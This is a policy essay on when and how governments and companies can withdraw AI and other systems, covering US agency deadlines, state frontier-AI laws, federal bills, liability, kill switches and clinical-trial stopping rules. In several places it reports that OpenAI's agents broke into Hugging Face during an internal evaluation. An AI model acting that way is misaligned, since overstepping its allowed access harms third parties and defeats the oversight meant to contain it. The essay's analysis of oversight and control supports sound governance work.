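| Agency stopped the system or pulled it back | Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or returned them to an earlier stage; Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
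| Agency decided the system was not high-impact | Two Microsoft Copilot tools at the Energy Department; a records system at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Agency waived a safeguard | Independent review of a document search tool at the Energy Department |
| System lacked some safeguards | NASA had not finished an independent review; EPA had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
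| Agency published no update | Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services |

The 2025 memorandum's section on high-impact AI does not provide for extensions, and FedScoop reported none. EPA said it was still confirming the status of its systems.

The deadline stopped some systems without anyone having to prove that they were harmful, but it is less clear whether agencies gave up anything they valued. Veterans Affairs kept 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and filled in the required information for all of them. The department reported this information itself, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards work. Some of the reclassifications may be right, since a general assistant such as Copilot is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights.

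Enforcement is weakest where an agency doesn't report at all. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. The department had published no update by the deadline, though a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone the app misidentifies can't sue under it. Only the agencies and a budget office can enforce the memorandum, and they all answer to the same president.

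### State laws on frontier models

In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful AI models. US politicians later turned against the idea, partly because they feared regulation would slow development. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, described an emerging consensus that companies should instead publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do about those risks.

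California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned this practice into law. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from internal use.

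No state official has to read the report before the release, and none can block it. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million if a company breaks the law, for example by ignoring its own framework. But the company writes that framework itself and can change it as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest closer to California's law.

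The ban would have given a court a standard for judging the outcome, which Judge Breyer found missing from US environmental law in the Sears Island case. It would not have required anyone outside the company to examine a model before release. The argument against the ban was that companies could not know in advance which risks a court would later call unreasonable, so they might hold back useful models.

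The remaining New York rules begin on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York officials will learn of an incident sooner than California officials, but they will have no more power than California officials to block a model.

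Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds an outside check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company has ignored its framework. But the audits aren't tied to model releases, so if they happen every January, a model released in February will have been in use for 11 months before the next one. Illinois officials will not approve models before release either.

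The best defence of these laws is that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California risked locking in bad rules if it acted too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if it waited. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose evidence and gives officials some means of checking it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

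Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a first step and say California still needs better evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. Two of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, one to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic. Their argument is still reasonable, but evidence helps only if somebody can act on it, and the office that receives California's reports cannot withdraw a model. It would have to persuade the company or wait for legislators to act.

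### From voluntary testing to a power to block

Congress considered much stronger powers as 2026 went on. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a House draft in June, the Great American AI Act, proposed a voluntary testing programme and would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. In July, a bipartisan group introduced the first FRONTIER Act, which required independent audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to replace varying state rules with a uniform national one.

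After the Hugging Face break-in, the debate moved towards stopping models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, though their draft would still have overridden state laws. That month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked the Senate for binding government standards and for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

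*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
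| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| How the government stops a release | Blocks a dangerous model | Withholds approval | Commerce Secretary blocks an unacceptably dangerous model |

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor (Maloy), is still a discussion draft.

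### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would bar a company from releasing a model until the regulator approved it, much as a finished nuclear reactor stays off until it has a licence. If the regulator only had a power to block, the company could release the model unless officials objected in time. Requiring approval would therefore give the company a strong reason to supply evidence quickly.

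Approval before release matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep running the model on their own computers, even if the government orders them to stop after a later review.

The main argument against requiring approval is that delay also does harm, as OpenAI complained when officials limited the release of GPT-5.6. Officials may be too cautious because the public will blame them for approving a dangerous model, but few people will notice the benefits lost while they hesitate over a safe one. Requiring approval may also favour large companies, which can more easily pay for the testing and withstand the wait.

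A shortage of staff would cause problems under either arrangement. Suppose an office can examine ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. Five models would wait in a queue that grows every year if companies need approval, or go on sale unexamined if the office can only block models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal for a check before release, warns that such a check is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep pace with new models. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

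Supporters of private assessors answer that the technology changes too fast for fixed government rules. Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom backed the first FRONTIER Act for this reason, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. He wants independent verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world results. Competition might make testing better and cheaper, but if companies choose their own verifiers, the most lenient ones may also get more business. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Their independence would depend heavily on who chooses and pays them.

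### Testing before internal use

The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Even that might not have prevented the attack, because evaluators need their own secure computers and live monitoring to run such tests safely.

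The bill also covers AI that speeds up AI development. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit could apply before there is a dangerous model to withdraw. But regulators would have to measure capability growth well enough to enforce the limit, and companies would worry about falling behind foreign competitors.

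Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law, giving the government time to write standards and hire evaluators. Until then, companies would have no detailed standards to meet, but the Commerce Secretary could halt a model by emergency order almost as soon as the bill became law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says that these orders are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

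Another bipartisan bill, introduced in July, focuses on models already running. It would require companies to build a way to shut them down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A reliable switch would keep a company from claiming that it can't stop its model. It would not reduce the losses caused by withdrawing the model, so officials might still hesitate to use it.

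### Liability for harm

A government can also let companies release what they like and make them pay for any damage. A court can award damages without taking a product away from its users, so users have less reason to defend it. The prospect of paying can also influence a company before release. In the threshold model, a developer that expects to pay for all of the harm must weigh pH against its own benefit.

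The economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works better when companies understand their risks and precautions better than regulators do.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation works better when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for.
- **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Regulation works better when victims can't tell who harmed them, or when the harm is spread so widely that nobody sues.
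- **Administrative cost.** Liability is often cheaper, because courts have to act only after harm has occurred, while a regulator must check everyone.

An example with invented numbers shows why ability to pay matters for frontier AI. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $1 billion would remove the risk. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it will skip the precaution if it cares only about profit. Regulators could require the precaution, or could make the company carry enough insurance to cover the harm.

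Companies usually know more about their models than governments do, which favours liability. That advantage is smaller when developers can't tell how their own model will behave, as OpenAI warned about Astra. Victims may also struggle to prove which model helped a hacker, or whether the hacker would have succeeded without it. Shavell concluded that when liability and regulation both have serious weaknesses, neither is best alone, and governments often do better to combine them.

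The SAFE AI Act would both set standards and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Depending on the final text, victims might not have to prove that a developer was careless. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm would give a company's other duties real consequences. It opposes a blanket safe harbour, which would protect companies from lawsuits in general, but considers liability the hardest part of the earlier proposal to turn into a workable standard. Legislators would have to decide, for instance, whether a company could use the government's approval of its model as a defence.

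California sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

By Shavell's criteria, this case suits liability unusually well. The victim is known, investigators have traced the attack to one company's agents, and OpenAI can probably afford to pay for the harm so far. The state could also cite the warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in June, though OpenAI could defend its choice of what to monitor. If California wins, companies will have a stronger financial reason to supervise models during testing, a stage that approval before release doesn't cover.

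Lawsuits of this kind could also harm safety, because companies may volunteer less after an incident if what they disclose helps states sue. Much of what the public knows about the break-in comes from OpenAI's own account and from investigators it let in. Lawmakers who rely on liability will therefore have a greater need for mandatory incident reports like those in SB 53.

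## What the cases share and where they differ

In seven of the fourteen cases below, somebody ended or paused a system, whereas a lawsuit for damages leaves the system running. Nobody measured the withdrawal costs, so the ratings of those costs are rough judgements.

| Case | If the reviewer does nothing | Withdrawal cost | Substitute | Who had the key information | Who had to prove the case | Outcome |
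|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's interim rule for steel plants | Stays in force | Moderate | Earlier deadlines | EPA and the plants | Nobody, since the challenge was moot | Unchanged |
| Airport body scanners | Run | High | Metal detectors, pat-downs | TSA | Challengers | Adjusted |
| Fermi 1 reactor | Stays off | Low | Other power stations | Company and AEC | Company | Unchanged |
| Shoreham reactor | Stays off | Low | Other power stations | LILCO and the county | LILCO | Ended |
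| Derrybrien wind farm | Runs | Moderate | Other power stations | Owner | Owner | Ended |
| Makena | Stays on sale | Low | No approved drug | Maker and FDA | Maker | Ended |
| Robodebt, 2017 review | Runs | Low | Checks by staff | Departments | Critics | Adjusted |
| Cruise | Runs | Low | Taxis, buses | Cruise and another agency | Cruise, once suspended | Paused |
| Waymo on freeways | Runs | Low | City streets, other cars | Waymo, police and motorists | Waymo, once banned | Paused |
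| Tesla Autopilot | Runs | Low | Ordinary driving | Tesla and NHTSA | NHTSA | Adjusted |
| GPT-4o's flattering update | Runs | Low | Previous version | OpenAI and its users | Testers with doubts | Ended |
| OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity evaluation | Runs | Low | A later test | OpenAI | Anyone who wanted to stop it | Unchanged until the break-in |
| Claude Fable 5 | Stays on sale | Low | Older models | Anthropic and Amazon's researchers | Anthropic, after the order | Paused, then adjusted |
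| GPT-5.6 | Goes on sale | Low | Older models | OpenAI and its testers | Nobody | Adjusted |

### What went with a usable veto

None of the seven systems that stopped was very hard to withdraw, but neither were most of the others. Australian officials could have gone back to checking debts by hand, and Tesla could have switched Autopilot off remotely. A system being easy to withdraw seems to make a veto possible without making anyone use it. Having a substitute explains even less about which systems stopped, because almost every system had one. The FDA withdrew Makena even though it had no approved alternative.

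The cases divide more clearly by who had the burden of proof. The operator had it in seven cases, and six of those systems stopped. Among the other seven, only GPT-4o's flattering update stopped, and OpenAI withdrew that itself. The comparison is partly circular, though, because Cruise, Waymo and Anthropic had the burden of proof only after a regulator had stopped them. Without those three, three of the four remaining systems in the first group stopped, still well above one of seven in the second, but there are very few cases.

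The regulators of Cruise, Waymo and Fable 5 could stop the system first and argue afterwards. Makena's maker also had to prove its case, but the drug stayed on sale while the dispute went on. The regulators of Cruise, Waymo and Fable 5 also had evidence from outside the company, whereas the Commonwealth Ombudsman relied on evidence from the departments he was investigating.

Fermi 1 does not fit the pattern well. Nobody relied on the reactor and the company had to show that it was safe, yet the AEC licensed it. Derrybrien is an exception in the other direction, because it closed after about sixteen years of operation. A court outside Ireland had made delay expensive, which suggests that a reviewer's incentives can matter more than the age of the system.

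These cases are well known, which makes them a poor guide to how often late review works. Suppose that 10 of 100 late reviews stop a system. If journalists cover all 10 but only 10 of the other 90, readers will think that half of late reviews stop something. Friends of Cancer Research counted accelerated approvals, including the obscure ones, and found that 45 of 344, or about 13%, had ended in withdrawal. Hindsight may also distort the ratings, because a withdrawal that went smoothly looks as if it was always going to be easy.

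### Permission that expires

When a permit has an end date, the operator must prove its case again without anyone having to issue an order. If the evidence is too weak for either side to prove its case, the system stays on under an open-ended permit but is turned off when an expiring one runs out.

The April 2026 deadline for US agencies' own AI worked roughly like this. But renewal can become routine. Derrybrien's first permissions had just expired when the bog gave way, and the authorities renewed them a month later without a new assessment. An end date doesn't make withdrawal less disruptive either, so a reviewer who fears the disruption will still be inclined to renew.

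A slow reviewer could also shut down a good system by failing to decide on its application. Under section 558 of the APA, if the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence lasts until the agency decides. This is fair to the holder, but a slow review again leaves the system running.

### Staged release under a cap

Capping the number of users lets the reviewer learn from real use while keeping the system easy to withdraw. The cap has to last until the review ends, because if it expires on a fixed date, the operator benefits from any delay in the review.

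In a close parallel from medicine, FDA's 2006 guidance suggests that a short trial with serious safety concerns could include pauses for experts to study the results before the next group of patients enrols. The limited release of GPT-5.6 also had a cap, but there was no published standard for when to lift it.

Small trials tend to miss rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of finding no case. The trial would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Early users may also differ from later ones, and they may like behaviour that should worry a reviewer, as early users did with the flattering GPT-4o.

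### A fallback and a tested withdrawal plan

An operator can reduce the loss from withdrawing a system by keeping the old method ready. In the threshold model, reducing that loss from 150 to 20 would lower the chance of danger that justifies withdrawal from 25% to 12%. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day because it still had the previous version.

OpenAI has since worked on stopping its systems faster. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool announced on 9 November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its safeguards at each stage from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI also trains models without an internet connection, and the work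 stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Stopping a model quickly helps most when it is attacking something. It helps much less when a hospital has built its appointments around the model and has nothing else to use once it stops. The hospital needs trained staff and working software to fall back on. Both deteriorate if nobody uses them, so clerks who haven't processed a claim by hand for five years can't immediately start again.

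An operator can find such problems by moving a small share of its work to the fallback for a day and measuring what goes wrong. Each test costs money and disrupts somebody, so operators will be tempted to write a plan and never test it. At Shoreham, the NRC relied on police who had never practised the evacuation.

### Independent access to data

A reviewer with its own access doesn't have to wait for an operator to admit a problem. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure workspace for them and rules on disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The pilot is a clear improvement on METR's six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but the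 assessors can't stop a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, provides for outside experts to read its risk reports with almost nothing redacted and publish their opinion. The experts must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a trust that helps govern the company must approve their selection. The policy requires this review only if the trust asks for it, or if Anthropic both has a model that can automate AI research and has removed important information from the public report.

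The outside reviewers' timing is weaker than their access, because Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide first. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, so a model could be in use for more than a month before anyone reads their objections. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's own review.

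### Boards that watch clinical trials

Researchers running clinical trials face a similar problem. They may learn halfway through that a treatment is harming people, when they have spent years on it and want it to work. Since the early 1960s, some trials have therefore had a monitoring board, a small group of outsiders who study the results as they arrive.

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft that has not yet replaced the 2006 guidance, describes who should sit on these committees. Most members are doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a statistician. Committees for risky trials may also include an ethicist. Apart from being paid to serve, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the company behind the trial or its direct competitors. FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. A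 committee can have as few as three members, and the doctors running the trial should not be among them.

In most such trials, only the board and the statisticians who prepare its reports may compare the results of the two groups. The company and the treating doctors don't see the comparison, because it could change how they run the trial. For example, a doctor who knew the drug was doing badly might stop enrolling the sickest patients. The board discusses the comparison in a closed session and then tells the company whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

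Some boards say even less. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, a trial of stopping antibiotics for patients with viral infections, the board tells the trial's leaders only whether it recommends continuing the trial.

A written charter sets out what the board will examine, when it will meet and what it may recommend. Everyone should agree to it before the first look at the results, and ideally before the first patient enrols, so that they choose the conditions for stopping before anyone knows whom those conditions will suit.

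### How a stopping boundary works

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. But a board that checks the results several times has several chances of a false alarm. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated the online experiments that companies use to compare versions of a product, and found that the false alarm rate rose above 8% with two checks at the 0.05 level and above 11% with four.

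In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of a treatment that had no effect. A researcher using the 0.05 significance level would have stopped the trial a fifth of the way through and announced a success. At a later check, 45 of 143 patients in one group had done well, against 29 of 143 in the other. This gap of 16 patients also looked significant, but by the end of the trial a gap of that size no longer was.

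A stopping boundary prevents most of these mistakes by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks. The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires p below 0.001 at every check before the last, then about 0.05 at the end. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts very strict and relaxes as results accumulate. For a single check halfway through, *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* gives the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for p as 0.0031 at that check and 0.0497 at the end.

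Suppose that a trial will give a drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. Halfway through, 60 of the first 500 patients on the placebo have died. Whether the board recommends stopping depends on the deaths among the first 500 patients on the drug:

| Deaths on the drug | p-value | Haybittle–Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.035 | Continue | Continue |
| 32 | 0.002 | Continue | Stop |
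| 30 | 0.0009 | Stop | Stop |

After 40 deaths, the drug looks a third better than the placebo. The result would be significant on an ordinary test, but under both boundaries the board should still wait.

Boards usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, which the FDA considers usually appropriate. If 60 patients had died on the drug and 40 on the placebo, the p-value would again be 0.035, but the board might well recommend stopping. Reviewers of a running system, by contrast, tend to ask for more proof of harm than they would have needed at the start. A trial board can be cautious because few people depend on the drug yet, and patients can often return to standard treatment.

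The conditions for stopping because of harm can be simple. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, the protocol for a cancer trial, requires a check after the first 80 patients. The trial stops at that point if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the other group.

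Even so, a monitoring board can only advise, and the company or the trial's leaders decide. Ciolino and colleagues also regard the boundaries as guides that a board can set aside for good reason. The board's advice probably carries weight because the people who receive it agreed to the conditions in advance and haven't seen the comparison. In the cancer trial, the leaders must also tell the ethics committee if they don't follow the board. A company that ignored its board might struggle to explain why if patients then died.

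### What happens when trials stop early

A stopping rule worked well in a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke. The researchers planned for 690 patients and checked the results after 174. The p-value was 0.004, below the stopping boundary of 0.0125, so they stopped enrolling. By then 221 patients had joined, and the estimated benefit hardly changed when the researchers included them all.

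Many trials that stop early for benefit exaggerate it. A board is most likely to stop a trial when chance has made a real effect look larger than it is, and the published result keeps that inflation. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that addressed the same questions and had not. If the ordinary trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the stopped ones would on average report a cut of about 43%. On 39 of the 63 questions, the ordinary trials taken together found no significant benefit. Having a formal stopping boundary made no clear difference to the exaggeration once the researchers adjusted for the number of events, such as deaths or heart attacks, recorded in each trial.

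Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, reached a similar result by simulating a million trials. In typical trials that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the reported one. The error was small in large trials, and a trial needed about 250 events to keep it below five percentage points. Fewer than 1% of the treatments that looked beneficial were harmful.

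*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* cites several statisticians who consider the bias from stopping trials early minimal, and one group that found more bias when reviewers left the stopped trials out of a combined analysis. Bassler's comparison may overstate this bias, because the trials that continue include some whose early results were poor by chance.

The same selection should affect systems stopped for harm, since an unlucky run of accidents can make a system look more dangerous than it is. That is a good reason to treat an early stop as a pause for investigation. It is also a reason not to widen a staged release as soon as the first results look excellent.

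### A boundary for an AI model

For ordinary harms, an AI company could copy the method almost directly. Suppose it gives a new model to 100,000 users while 100,000 similar users keep the old one, and an outside board counts serious incidents in both groups. The company agrees in advance to pause if the new model causes 15 or more of the first 20 incidents. If the two models were equally safe, that would happen about 2% of the time.

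The board can't rely on incident counts to prevent a catastrophe, because even one would be too many. It needs an earlier warning, such as what the model can do in tests. AI companies' safety frameworks contain thresholds of this kind, and OpenAI uses two, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so it needs safeguards before release. If a model could open new routes to severe harm, OpenAI classes it as Critical and also requires safeguards during development.

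In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity skills in the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. It acted on that uncertainty, much as a trial board acts on possible harm. But the threshold determined which safeguards Astra needed, and OpenAI released the model in September after deciding that those safeguards were in place.

Companies have also moved their thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), the April 2025 revision allowed the company to consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, or a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began another rewrite after Astra neared the Critical threshold.

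Anthropic's changes went further. In its first policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough below the threshold. After finishing one round of assessments three days late, it also doubled the interval between them to six months, which it said would avoid rushed work.

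The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if only careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delaying models that can automate AI research if it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also commits to a delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

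Under Anthropic's definition, a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic adjusted this definition in April and July 2026, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some of this revision is reasonable, because tests of AI go out of date quickly, whereas a trial measures something familiar, such as deaths. Anthropic says that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance. Google DeepMind (2025) also sharpened its definitions, and in April 2026 it added another set of capability levels. Even so, these companies write the threshold, run most of the tests and can change the threshold after seeing the results.

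In clinical trials, people who have seen the comparison between groups should not redesign the trial, except to protect patients. A similar rule would help AI companies. A company could tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only for models it has not yet tested. It would sometimes have to hold back a harmless model because of a badly written threshold, but it could no longer loosen the threshold to release a model it had already tested.

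### Objections to a strong veto

**Delay withholds benefits.** Suppose a system would bring a benefit of 100 spread evenly over two years, and do harm of 1,000 if it is dangerous. A month's review gives up about 4 of the benefit, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing the full harm. A medicine for a fatal disease is different, because patients can die during a month's wait and may have no other treatment. Delay is therefore a strong objection to long reviews of urgently needed systems, but a weak one to a short review of a chatbot that replaces one released a month earlier. Wrongly refusing a safe system loses much more benefit than a month's delay, and staged release reduces that loss because some people can use the system while the review continues.

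The best argument for late review is that tests before release miss things that only show up in use. California could not have learned from a laboratory test how Cruise would behave with regulators after a crash. But a capped release also produces evidence from use, and the reviewer can still act on it easily, so the argument doesn't justify giving everyone the system at once.

**Companies can capture reviewers.** The stronger a reviewer's veto, the more a company gains by influencing the reviewer. Strict independence rules help, but the FDA warns that overly strict ones would exclude the most knowledgeable experts, who have usually worked with the industry. Governments could instead require approval from two separate reviewers. If each misses 20% of dangerous systems and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. But if each also blocks 10% of safe systems, together they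 block 19%. Two reviewers who rely on the same company's data will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

**Officials may use a veto for political ends.** Some observers suspected this when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. An official can also favour a friendly company by leaving its dangerous product alone, which attracts less attention. Conditions fixed in advance make both abuses easier to see, because anyone can compare the decision with the rule. A law could also require officials to publish their reasons, offer a prompt hearing as California's DMV does, and present evidence to renew an emergency order, which would otherwise lapse. Each of these protections gives a company with a dangerous system another chance to get it back on the market, so the system should stay off until the hearing is over.
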